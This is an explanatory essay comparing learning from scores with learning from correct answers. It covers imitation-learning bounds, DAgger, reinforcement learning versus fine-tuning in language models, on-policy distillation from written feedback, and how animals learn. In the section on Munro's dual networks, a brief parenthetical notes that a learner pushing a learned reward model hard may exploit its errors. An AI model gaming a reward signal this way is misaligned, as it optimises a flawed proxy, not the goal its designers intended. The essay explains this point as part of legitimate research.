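A learner driver can watch an instructor drive, or take the wheel while the instructor calls out how to steer. The feedback is instructive either way, because the instructor supplies the correct actions. But a learner who only watches sees the positions the instructor steers into, while a learner at the wheel gets corrections for the positions they steer into themselves.

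Comparisons of a critic with a teacher often change two things at once, namely what the feedback tells the learner and whose attempts it concerns. Either can change without the other:

| | Correct answers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own attempts | Correction: an instructor tells the learner driver how to steer at each moment | Ordinary reinforcement learning: a chess program plays and finds out whether it won |
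| Someone else's attempts | Copying demonstrations: a program studies recordings of an expert driver | Learning from logged scores: a program studies hospital records of treatments and recoveries |

Training is *on-policy* when the learner produced the situations and attempts it learns from, as in the top row. Logged scores are the most restrictive combination. The program can learn from the hospital records how well the doctors' treatments worked, but not how well a treatment that no doctor tried would have worked. It can still do better than the doctors by favouring whichever of their treatments worked best.

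### How a perfect teacher can produce a bad driver

Barto and Dietterich describe a program that learns to steer down a highway from recordings of an expert. Each example pairs the car's position on the road with the expert's steering. A good driver never lets the wheels leave the road, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back onto it. If the program makes one mistake near the edge, the car's right wheels leave the road, and the program's next action could be anything because the recordings don't include that position. The program can therefore crash even if it steers correctly in 99.99% of the expert's positions.

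Barto and Dietterich conclude that supervised learning can't solve such tasks even with a perfect teacher. A program that drives for itself and gets a large negative reward for crashing will learn to avoid crashes and to keep away from the edge.

A teacher can also supply situations that the recordings lack. Barto and Dietterich mention ALVINN, an automated steering project that used knowledge about driving to generate artificial training examples, including some in which the car was far off the road. But a learner that uses scores can become better than any teacher. Human experts changed how they played certain backgammon positions after studying TD-Gammon, a program that learned the game by reinforcement.

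### Errors that compound

Suppose the car makes ten steering decisions a second for 100 seconds, so T = 1,000 steps. In positions the expert visits, the copy has a chance ε = 0.0001 of making a mistake at each decision. If it recovered from every mistake immediately, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per drive. If it never recovers, about 10% of drives go wrong, with an average of about 500 decisions left after the first mistake, so the average over all drives is about 50 wrong decisions. On a drive twice as long, a first mistake is about twice as likely and is followed by about twice as many wrong decisions, so the average roughly quadruples.

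Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general rule, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, a copy's total penalty exceeds its teacher's by at most T²ε. In the driving example, this limit is 100. The limit can't be improved in general, because on some tasks the extra penalty does grow with T².

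Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The teacher drives, and the program learns to copy the recordings.
2. The program drives, and the teacher gives the correct steering for every position the program gets into.
3. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times, and the designer keeps the version that does best in a final test.

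If a policy errs with probability ε in the positions it reaches itself, its total cost is at most uTε higher than the teacher's. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, if the teacher could bring the car back at a cost of 5, the limit would be 0.5 instead of 100. If a single mistake sends the car off a bridge, u can be as large as T, and the limit for correction is then no better than the limit for copying.

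The two limits measure ε over different positions, though. For the copy, ε is the error rate in positions the teacher reaches. For the corrected learner, it also includes positions that result from the learner's own mistakes, where it may be harder to keep errors rare. DAgger also requires a teacher who stays available throughout training.

### When copying is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a learner that copies an expert can do as well as one that the expert corrects, provided it trains on −ln π(correct action), the usual loss for language models, instead of a count of its mistakes.

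Adding up this loss over a whole demonstration gives −ln of the probability that the learner would have taken every recorded action. The training therefore favours policies that could reproduce entire drives. The older analysis limited only the share of wrong steps, so it had to allow for the worst case, in which those steps are scattered over as many drives as possible and each one ruins the rest of its drive. Foster and colleagues instead limit the chance that the learner departs from the teacher anywhere in a drive. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, this chance shrinks in proportion to ln|Π|/n, however long the drive is. A departure costs at most R, the largest possible total reward. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner falls short of the teacher by no more than

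8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

For a task that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.014, whether the task takes 10 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the limit grows with T, not with T². Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this in general without further assumptions about the candidate policies, even if the learner can consult the teacher while following its own path.

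The result depends on several conditions:

- One of the candidate policies must match the teacher's. If the teacher uses a mirror that the program's camera doesn't show, none will.
- The teacher must always act the same way in the same situation. With an unpredictable teacher, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with T², although correction doesn't solve that problem in general either.
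- The same parameters must govern every step. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| itself grows with T, and correction can still help.

In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy didn't fall further short as the task got longer. Foster and colleagues describe their results for language generation as more nuanced. They also accept that correction probably helps in practice, and think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

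Language models meet the condition about shared parameters, but a small model may be unable to match a larger one that it copies. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the usual argument for on-policy training is that the learner can learn to recover from its mistakes. But a language model can only add tokens, so it isn't clear that it can recover without a way to backtrack.

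### What happens when the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) by changing the rules of a task after training. The model was the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision, which reads text and images. In a card game, it had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, it followed directions through real streets, using compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt stated the rules each time.

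Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of card games solved, or of correct navigation steps, under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
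| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Changes in appearance had a similar effect. When the model trained on routes in New York and then navigated other cities, its success rate rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with fine-tuning.

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably reflects a serious failure to follow new instructions, not a loss of the ability to navigate. A model that chose at random among a handful of permitted directions would score much higher than 1.3%. More likely, the model kept answering with compass directions regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

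The experiment doesn't show whether the advantage came from the scores or from the model's practice on its own attempts, because the two methods differed in both. Unlike the other method, reinforcement learning also used a checking program that sent the model a written message after each try, and the model could then try again. Reinforcement learning raised performance on the changed card rules by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round and the same amount of computation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice at revising an answer.

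Reinforcement learning also depended on the model first learning from a teacher's examples. When Chu and colleagues skipped this initial fine-tuning, every run failed, because the original model's output was too rambling for the checking program to find an answer to score. But too much fine-tuning on one rule did damage that reinforcement learning couldn't undo.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the generalization gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in models that read images by filtering the fine-tuning examples. If better examples are enough to close it, fine-tuning generalizes worse because of which examples are chosen, not because it learns from correct answers. The paper also notes that small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs than after reinforcement learning.

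### Why training on one's own attempts causes less forgetting

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this with a 3-billion-parameter language model that learned mathematics, science questions or how to use software tools, and with a robot model that learned to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the best trade-offs between new and old skills under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

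To find the cause, they built a small version of the problem using images of handwritten digits. A program had to answer each image with a digit, and if the image showed an odd digit, any odd digit counted as correct. The program had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it forgot.

Suppose that for an image of a 7, the program gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.5, the 4 a probability of 0.4 and the 7 a probability of 0.1. A critic accepts 1 and 7 and rejects 4. If the program keeps only its accepted guesses, its new probabilities are 0.83 for the 1 and 0.17 for the 7, in the same proportion as before. A teacher who always gives the label 7 moves it much further, though the critic would have accepted either answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance from the old probabilities p to the new ones q as

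Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a)).

The divergence from the starting program is 0.51 for the program that keeps its own accepted guesses and 2.3 for the one that copies the label. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only accepted guesses gives the smallest possible divergence for a program that is always right. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards also ends at the successful policy closest to where it started.

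In the digit experiment, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. In the language models it accounted for 71%. (These figures use the divergence with p and q swapped. The version in the proof did almost as well in the digit experiment, at 93%.)

Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the program's original probabilities and used them for ordinary supervised training. The program forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a program that had already learned by reinforcement gave about the same trade-off as the reinforcement learning itself. So a learner can avoid forgetting without a critic or practice on its own attempts, if the teacher happens to choose answers close to what the learner would have said.

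Teachers rarely do, which is why practice matters. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science questions with four methods:

- GRPO learned from the model's own answers, both right and wrong.
- REINFORCE, with rewards of 1 and 0, learned only from the model's own right answers.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained on correct answers from outside.
- SimPO used the same outside answers and contrasted them with wrong answers that another model had written.

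The model forgot less with the two methods that used its own answers than with the two that used answers from other people or models. SimPO comes closest to learning from logged scores, since it adds verdicts on someone else's attempts. Those verdicts had little effect on forgetting compared with changing whose attempts the model learned from. This evidence comes from a single task, and SimPO also has its own loss function, but it counts against a rival explanation by Lai and colleagues, who attribute the lower forgetting to learning from wrong answers.

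None of the four methods gave the model correct answers along its own attempts.

### Correcting every token

*On-policy distillation* fills that gap, and resembles DAgger for text:

1. The learner writes an answer.
2. A teacher model, often a stronger one, reads it. At each position it gives its own probabilities for the next token, given what the learner has written so far.
3. Training moves the learner's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

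The teacher's probabilities at a position cover tokens the learner didn't choose, and they would be the same whichever token the learner chose there. The feedback is therefore instructive, even though the learner wrote the attempt. If the training program looked up only the teacher's probability for the token the learner wrote at each position, the feedback would instead be a score for each of those tokens.

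This lets researchers keep the learner's own attempts and change only the feedback. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, did so with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and 7,500 real user requests. A feedback model assessed each of the learner's answers against a list of criteria. In the reinforcement-learning version, it gave the answer a mark from 1 to 10. In the other version, it wrote general advice, such as replacing vague praise with concrete details. A copy of the learner read this advice and acted as the teacher. The learner, which did not see the advice, was trained to write as the copy would after reading it.

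On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo initially won 43.6% of comparisons. Training on marks raised this to 45.9%, and training on the teacher's probabilities to 50.8%. The 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen, rose from 34.5% to 37.3% with marks and to 40.0% with probabilities. Each model provided its own feedback. When GPT-4o provided the feedback for Qwen, marks did slightly better than probabilities on this test, at 38.2% against 37.4%, but slightly worse on the other four tests.

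Marks also improved results more on the training requests, while the teacher's probabilities improved them more on new requests. If reinforcement learning generalised because of its scores, one would expect the opposite.

The comparison has some limitations. A page of advice can contain far more information than a mark, so the experiment changed the amount of feedback as well as its kind. GPT-4o both wrote the criteria and judged the final answers. The teacher's only advantage over the learner was the advice it had read, so the experiment doesn't show how much a stronger teacher would add. But it does show that a learner can keep the benefits of practice without relying on scores.

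On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can continue sensibly from the learner's text, even when that text contains mistakes. If an early mistake has ruined the answer, the teacher's later corrections can't fix it. DAgger has the same limitation when a mistake can't be undone, such as driving a car off a bridge. And because the learner is trained to match the teacher's behaviour, even perfect training would only make it as good as the teacher.

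### When judging is simpler than producing

Practice on one's own attempts can help even when nobody outside supplies any new information. Swamy and colleagues gave two versions of a model the same human preferences between pairs of summaries, most of which other models had written:

- The offline version trained directly on the pairs with DPO, a method that makes the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one.
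- The online version first used the pairs to train a second model to score summaries. The writer then produced 25 summaries of each text, the scoring model ranked them, and the writer trained with DPO on its own best and worst.

The scoring model learned about people's preferences only from the pairs, so the online version had no more human judgement to work with. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two versions should end with the same policy if the scorer and the writer can represent the same range of preferences and training finds the best solution. In practice the online version won, and its lead in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points when they varied the number of pairs.

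More practice alone doesn't explain the result, because nearly tripling the number of texts to summarise hardly helped. Swamy and colleagues propose that people judge summaries by a simpler rule than the one needed to write good ones. In their example of a maze, a program can recognise a good route by checking that it reaches the goal without going through a wall, but to walk one it has to know the right direction at every point. A limited number of preferences may be enough to learn the simple rule for judging, and practice then turns that rule into a policy. The offline version has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the same preferences.

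In support, they found that a scoring model much smaller than the model writing the summaries picked out good ones almost as well as a scoring model as large as the writing model. They also predicted that the online advantage would disappear if judging became as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways.

When the summaries were only two words long, the online version gained at most about 1 point. This is weak evidence by itself, since two words leave little room for improvement. The other test scored a summary by how many words it shared, in order, with one particular human summary. A model can judge by that standard only if it knows the human summary, and then it can simply write it out. Online training didn't improve this score. Another round of offline training raised it slightly, so the model hadn't already reached the maximum.

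These experiments cover one task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited preference data, because the data would then determine the right policy directly. They also expect a larger advantage on tasks that require longer planning, but they did not test this.

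## Turning scores into targets and targets into scores

A designer who has one kind of feedback can sometimes make the other kind from it. Turning labels into scores is easy: in the digit task, a few lines of code can compare each guess with the label and return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Barto and Dietterich note that this works for any supervised task, since one can always give larger rewards for smaller losses. They add that it isn't clear why anyone would want to, because the new task is harder. The program now has to search for a label that the designer could have given it.

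In general, there is no way to turn a score back into a target. If there are ten possible labels, a record that the program guessed 1 and scored 0 fits the nine other labels equally well, so no calculation on that record can identify the right one.

One could still use supervised learning to predict the scores and then choose the action with the highest prediction. But even small prediction errors can put the wrong action on top. Suppose the signal strengths at four street corners are 1, 3, 4 and 4.2, and the phone walker's map shows 1, 3, 4.2 and 4. The map's total squared error is only 0.08, but a walker who follows it will choose the third corner instead of the fourth. Barto and Dietterich suggest an extra requirement: if one recorded action earned more than another, the model must also predict more for it. This problem can be solved, but it is no longer ordinary supervised learning, and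 the requirement covers only actions that somebody has tried.

In tasks with many steps, such as driving, the learner's choices also determine which situations it must learn to handle. Learning a value function resembles supervised learning in that each situation comes with a number to predict, but the learner derives that number from its own later predictions, and the mix of situations shifts as its policy changes.

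Even so, designers often turn scores into targets. They can do this when they have information besides the score, and the methods differ mainly in where that information comes from.

### Assuming the opposite after a loss

In blackjack, a player repeatedly chooses whether to take another card or stand, trying to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Widrow and colleagues built a program that learned the game from targets they derived from wins and losses. After a win, they trained it as if each of its decisions had been correct, and after a loss, as if the opposite of each decision had been correct. Although the program started with no knowledge of the game or its aim, it came close to the optimal strategy that the mathematician Edward Thorp had worked out.

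When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a number is prime, a learner told that one is wrong can infer that the other is right. But in a game of chance, a loss doesn't always mean a bad decision.

Suppose that with one hand, standing wins 60% of the time and taking a card wins 30%. When the program stands, 60% of its targets are "stand". When it takes a card, it loses 70% of the time, so 70% of its targets are "stand". Most of the targets are therefore right whichever choice it makes. With a worse hand, standing might win 20% of the time and taking a card 25%. Most of the targets are then the choice the program didn't make, so it keeps switching between the two, like the learner with two poor medical treatments. This switching loses few extra games if both choices are almost equally bad, which may be why the program still played well.

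### Copying only the successes

Another option is to ignore the failures. In *filtered imitation*, the learner makes many attempts and trains on the ones the critic judges successful, as if a teacher had supplied them. Tayal and colleagues give the example of STaR, a 2022 method in which a language model writes out its reasoning for each problem and trains on the attempts that reach the correct answer. The improved model then repeats the process.

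Here the learner produces the targets, and the critic only selects among them. The method needs no assumption about what the right answer would have been after a failure, so it handles chance outcomes better than the blackjack rule does. The doctor's two treatments, for example, cure 10% and 20% of patients. If she gives each treatment to half of a large group, two-thirds of her successes will come from the better one. If she copies the proportions among her successes after each round, she will use the better treatment 67% of the time in the next round, 80% in the one after that, and then 89%.

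Progress is much slower if the cure rates are 80% and 90%. Each round multiplies her odds of choosing the better treatment by only 90/80, or 1.125, so after ten rounds she chooses it about 76% of the time. The filter discards the failures, which are more informative than the cures because the worse treatment fails twice as often.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that filtered imitation amounts to learning from rewards of 1 and 0 without a baseline. In the paper's experiments, filtered imitation did worse than methods that used a baseline.

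The filter can also let through bad attempts. If it checks only the final answer, an attempt that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning will pass, and the learner will copy that reasoning. Some versions have no answer key and instead keep attempts that match the answer most attempts agree on, or let the model judge its own work. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model's biases may grow over repeated rounds if the same model writes and judges the attempts.

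### Treating a miss as a hit on another target

A robot tries to push a puck to a mark 10 cm away, and the puck stops at 7 cm. The critic gives this attempt a 0. But the push would have been right for a 7 cm goal, so the designer can relabel it as a demonstration of how to reach 7 cm. After enough misses at different distances, the robot can use the relabeled pushes to estimate the one for 10 cm.

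This is called *hindsight relabelling*. In 2017, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used it in hindsight experience replay, a method that changes the goal of a stored attempt and recalculates its reward. Later methods copy the relabelled attempts directly. Relabelling provides extra information because it uses where the puck stopped, which the 0 leaves out, and because any stopping place could have been the goal.

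Relabelling helps only if reaching one goal teaches the learner something about reaching another. On the lock with 20 switches, every failed attempt is a perfect demonstration of how to produce the setting the learner tried, but the learner could already produce any setting and still doesn't know which one opens the lock.

Luck is also a problem. A gambler who wins £1,000 at roulette has a record of bets that won that amount, but copying those bets is unlikely to win it again.

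### Following the slope of a predicted score

A score doesn't show which way to change an action, but a good enough model of the scores does. In 1987, Munro, in *A Dual Back-Propagation Scheme for Scalar Reward Learning*, described a system of two neural networks that works like this:

1. The acting network's outputs are replaced with random ones, and a second network learns to predict the reward from the situation and the outputs. Munro calls this stage "flailing".
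2. The second network stops learning, and the acting network takes over the outputs.
3. The training program calculates how the predicted reward would change if each output rose slightly, and adjusts the acting network to move its outputs in the direction of higher predicted reward.

The second network turns a single number into a separate correction for every output. The direction of each correction comes from comparing many earlier scores, on the assumption that similar actions earn similar rewards.

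To see how this can go wrong, suppose a learner sets a thermostat to a temperature a and receives a reward of 10 − (a − 21)², which is highest at 21 degrees. The reward would be 8.79 at 19.9 degrees and 9.19 at 20.1. The slope around 20 degrees is therefore (9.19 − 8.79)/0.2 = 2 per degree, and the learner should turn the heating up. Now suppose the learner's model of the reward overestimates the first value by 0.3 and underestimates the second by the same amount. It predicts 9.09 and 8.89, which gives a slope of −1, so the learner turns the heating down, even though both predictions are within 4% of the true rewards. If the model had instead overestimated every reward by 100, the errors would have cancelled in the subtraction and the slope would still have been 2.

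Munro's own results show a gap between predicted and actual rewards. In one experiment, the acting network had to learn two logical functions, AND and OR, from a reward that could not exceed 0.8. After 20,000 training examples, the predicted reward for two of the four possible inputs was 0.829, which is more than the maximum, while the actual reward was 0.264. After 100,000 examples the prediction was 0.850 and the actual reward had risen to 0.507. The predicted slope was good enough for the network to keep improving, although the predictions themselves were far too high. (A learner that pushes such a model hard enough may instead end up exploiting its errors.)

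In a harder version of the task, one of the outputs settled near 1 for an input where the correct value was −1. The actual reward for that input was still only 0.015 after 300,000 examples. The predicted reward had hardly changed either, so the network was probably stuck in a region where the slope was close to zero.

Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart (1992) studied a related case, in which a teacher supplies the desired result but not the action that produces it. For example, an archer can see that her arrow landed 3 metres short. Suppose her model predicts that raising the bow by one degree adds 2 metres, when it really adds 1.5. She raises it by 1.5 degrees, and the next arrow lands 0.75 metres short. She corrects the same way again, and the third lands less than 20 centimetres short. Her model overestimates the effect by a third, but she corrects for the actual miss each time, so the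 model only needs to get the direction right and the size roughly right. The thermostat learner can't correct itself this way, because nobody has told it the best possible score or how far its own score is from that.

Deterministic policy gradient methods, which date from 2014, extend the idea to tasks with many steps. They adjust the policy so that its actions move up the slope of a learned value function. This suits actions such as setting a steering angle or a temperature, which can change by small amounts. The method doesn't apply directly to choosing words, because there is no token halfway between "bus" and "train".

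### Comments between a score and an answer

Language models can also get extra information from written comments on their attempts. Song and colleagues place comments between scores and demonstrations. A comment can locate a mistake or suggest a fix, so it gives more information than a score, and it takes less work to produce than a full solution. Comments are also plentiful, since users complain about answers and programming tools print error messages.

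According to Ye and colleagues, a score from 1 to 10 can contain at most 3.3 bits of information, while a comment of 1,024 tokens could in theory contain about 17,600. They stress that the second figure is an upper limit and that the useful part may be far smaller.

A model that can revise its work after reading a comment doesn't necessarily do better next time without a comment. Song and colleagues found that rewarding a model for both its first and its revised attempts improved the revisions but had little effect on the first attempts, so they tried two remedies.

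In one method, the model learns to produce the revised answer on the first attempt, without seeing the comment. This resembles filtered imitation, but the comment makes successes more common. If 20% of first attempts succeed and every revision does, comparing the revisions with one another gives an update of zero. Song and colleagues instead use the average score of the first attempts as the baseline, which gives each revision an advantage of 0.8.

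The other remedy is to train the model to predict the comment. Every word of the comment then becomes a target, so even a failed attempt gives the model something to learn from. Song and colleagues report that both methods beat ordinary score-based training on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

### Turning a comment into a target for every token

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) turns comments into targets without needing a revised answer. The comments are text that the environment returns about the model's answer, such as an error message or a failed test. As in Ye and colleagues' experiment with written advice, the method is on-policy distillation, and the model acts as its own teacher after reading the comments.

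In one example, a user asks for a program that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes code that counts up to n + 1 and stops just before it. The feedback is "Don't include n". Suppose the model had given the plus sign a probability of 0.9, and gives it 0.05 after reading the feedback. The push on that token is

ln(0.05/0.9) ≈ −2.9,

while tokens whose probabilities barely change get a push close to zero. The comment never identified the faulty token. That information came from the model's existing ability to understand the comment, a dependence that *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) also points out.

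The text can also be a plain record of what happened next. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a method that re-evaluates an agent's recorded action once its consequence is known. The learner can get targets from the action even if it failed.

### How large the gains are

Hübotter and colleagues tested their method on 131 recent programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter model that initially solved 27.9% of them. Training on scores with GRPO raised this to 41.2%, while their method, which trains on the converted feedback, raised it to 48.8%. Their method also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

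Part of the gain came from having a separate correction for each token. But the method still beat GRPO with the corrections averaged into a single number for the whole answer, so the content of the feedback also helped.

Unlike right-or-wrong marks, feedback of this kind can help before the learner has succeeded. Hübotter and colleagues picked very hard problems, on which the original model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. The model found solutions in about a third as many attempts when it learned from error messages as it needed with repeated sampling.

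Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, report a larger difference. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 282 mathematics problems and tested it with 12 attempts at each of 30 others. Training on marks gave an accuracy of 19.7%. When the model acted as its own teacher, accuracy was 30.6% if the teacher read a reference solution and 35.8% if it read step-by-step comments on the model's own attempt. The gap between these two kinds of teaching is less certain than their advantage over marks, because it is only 19 answers out of 360 and Kara and Ersoy chose the best version of each model by its results on the same 30 problems.

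The comments in this experiment were also close to being answers. A much larger model, which was given the reference solution, wrote them. It copied the learner's correct steps, replaced the first wrong step with the right one, and completed the solution.

### What the gains depend on

The learner must already be good at using comments. In tests by Hübotter and colleagues, their method had a small advantage over GRPO with small models, and the advantage grew with model size. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older family, the method did worse than GRPO. Mixing in ordinary rewards helped the weakest of the newer models but slightly held back the stronger ones.

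It also matters whether the feedback includes a solution. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% when the model saw only error messages and test results, 42.6% when it instead saw one of its own successful attempts at the same problem, if it had one, and 48.3% with both. Where the tasks provided only scores, Hübotter and colleagues used successful attempts as the only feedback. This method averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, against 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO scored higher in three of the ten comparisons.

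The form of a comment can affect training in unexpected ways. Kara and Ersoy found that when a comment read "This step is correct" but didn't repeat the step, training made the correct step less likely, because the model acting as teacher had no original wording to copy and gave other phrasings higher probability. When a comment quoted a mistake before correcting it, the teacher tended to repeat the mistake. A person would have understood both comments, but the training target comes from how the comment changes the model's next-token probabilities.

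Ye and colleagues tested several kinds of text with a 1.7-billion-parameter learner and a 4-billion-parameter model that provided the feedback. The first column of figures shows scores on new user requests, and the second shows accuracy on a separate instruction-following test.

| What the training used | New requests | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Marks from 1 to 10 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
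| One of ten stock pieces of advice | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| The full written assessment | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| The list of criteria, with no feedback on the answer | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| General advice based on the assessment | 68.6 | 68.8 |

A choice from ten stock pieces of advice contains at most as much information as a mark from 1 to 10, and it helped less. But the criteria alone did better than marks on new requests, even though nobody had assessed the learner's answer. Much of the benefit in this experiment may therefore come from showing the teacher what a good answer needs, and little from the assessment itself. The assessment more clearly helped by avoiding the loss in following instructions. Ye and colleagues suggest that criteria and full assessments make the teacher write more like a critic than like someone doing the task.

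Training can also become unstable because the teacher is the learner itself and changes with it. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change as fast as the learner, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher and about 50% with a slowly changing one. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that on chemistry questions a frozen teacher worked best, and that the fastest-changing one left the model worse than before training.

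A good teacher isn't always enough either. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) examined models that alternate between searching for information and writing. These models often did better with feedback in their input, but training didn't reliably teach them to do as well without it. Limiting the teacher's changes improved the results substantially. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places each comment just before the turn it concerns and trains only on that turn. It also adds an ordinary reward, because the comments alone might not produce stable results.

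All these methods also assume that the comments are right. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to follow comments may learn to follow wrong ones too. They add that no theory yet establishes when written feedback improves learning.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A driver takes a toll road to work every morning, although a free road takes only ten minutes longer. A program can copy her choice, but that won't help it choose a road if the toll doubles. If the designer could work out from her choices what she is trying to achieve, the program could choose sensibly in new situations and perhaps find a better route than hers. Researchers call inferring a person's goals from their behavior *inverse reinforcement learning*.

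The difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The driver may value ten minutes more than the toll, or she may dislike traffic lights, or her employer may be paying. If she always makes the best choice, her behaviour shows only that

r(toll road) ≥ r(free road),

which infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all, since every action is then equally good.

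Her occasional exceptions could reveal more. A common assumption is that people choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how consistently they choose the better option. If she takes the toll road 80% of the time, then

β × [r(toll road) − r(free road)] = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

This still determines only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. It also can't distinguish a strong preference that she follows carelessly from a weak one that she follows carefully.

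Watching her in more situations narrows the possibilities. If she switches to the free road whenever the toll rises above £4, she probably values the ten minutes at about £4. But this inference assumes that she knows her options and chooses well. If she has never heard of the free road, the program will infer that she dislikes it, because it can't distinguish an unusual preference from a mistake using demonstrations alone.

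## How people and animals learn from grades and from examples

A squirrel learns to leap between branches without anyone showing it which muscles to move. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the textbook author argued in September 2025 that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature". He was explaining why he thinks language models start in the wrong place, but one can assess his claim about animals separately. His argument was roughly this:

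1. To learn an action by supervised learning, an animal needs examples of the action it should take.
2. Animals don't get such examples. They see what follows their actions, and which events follow other events. An infant who waves its hands or moves its eyes has no target for those movements.
3. Animals therefore learn by prediction and by trial and error. Sutton said that psychologists recognise basic learning processes of both kinds, but none called imitation.

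When Patel brought up school, Sutton conceded that he shouldn't have said "never", but he called formal schooling an exception that nobody should base a theory on.

Learning by prediction, which Sutton accepts, involves instructive feedback. A squirrel that lands on a thin branch finds out whether the branch holds, regardless of what the squirrel predicted. Rothschild makes a similar reply to Sutton. He grants that there are no labelled training sets in nature, but points to theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and the next moment of experience serves as the label. Sutton himself told Patel that predictions have a "ground truth" because one sees what happens, so his claim can be right only about actions.

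### What a child hears and what its tongue must do

Patel objected that children copy the sounds their parents make. Sutton answered that a child may want to make the same sound but has no target for the actions needed to make it. Both have a point, because a child who hears "ball" has a correct example of the sound but not of the tongue and lip movements that produce it.

Someone reaching for a cup can see that their hand is 5 cm too far left, but not how to change the commands to their arm muscles. Barto (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, calls this the "distal error problem", a term from Jordan and Rumelhart. The archer whose arrow fell short has the same problem, and she solves it with her model of the bow.

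The other solution is to turn the miss into a score. Barto describes a simulated arm whose controller set six numbers before each movement. The reward was highest when the hand reached the target and stopped there. After a few thousand movements, the arm was reasonably accurate, even for starting points and targets it hadn't practised. Barto notes that learning from a score usually takes more practice than using a model, but that in some tasks it is easier to learn the right actions than to model their effects.

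An animal rarely finds out what its muscles should have done, but it often sees, hears or feels the result it should have produced. It can therefore have an instructive signal without labelled motor commands. Barto points out that a human trainer can partly make up for the missing commands by physically guiding the learner's movements.

Songbirds learn from both an example and trial and error. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until his own resembles it. He can't tell from the adult's song how to move his vocal muscles, so he tries movements and listens to the results. A bird that goes deaf before this practice never develops a normal song.

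In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches while distorting parts of the song the birds heard themselves sing. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when a syllable that was often distorted was left unchanged. We would expect this pattern if the neurons signal whether a result was better or worse than predicted. The bird seems to grade his own attempts against the song he memorised, much as a simple program can use a digit's correct label to mark a guess right or wrong.

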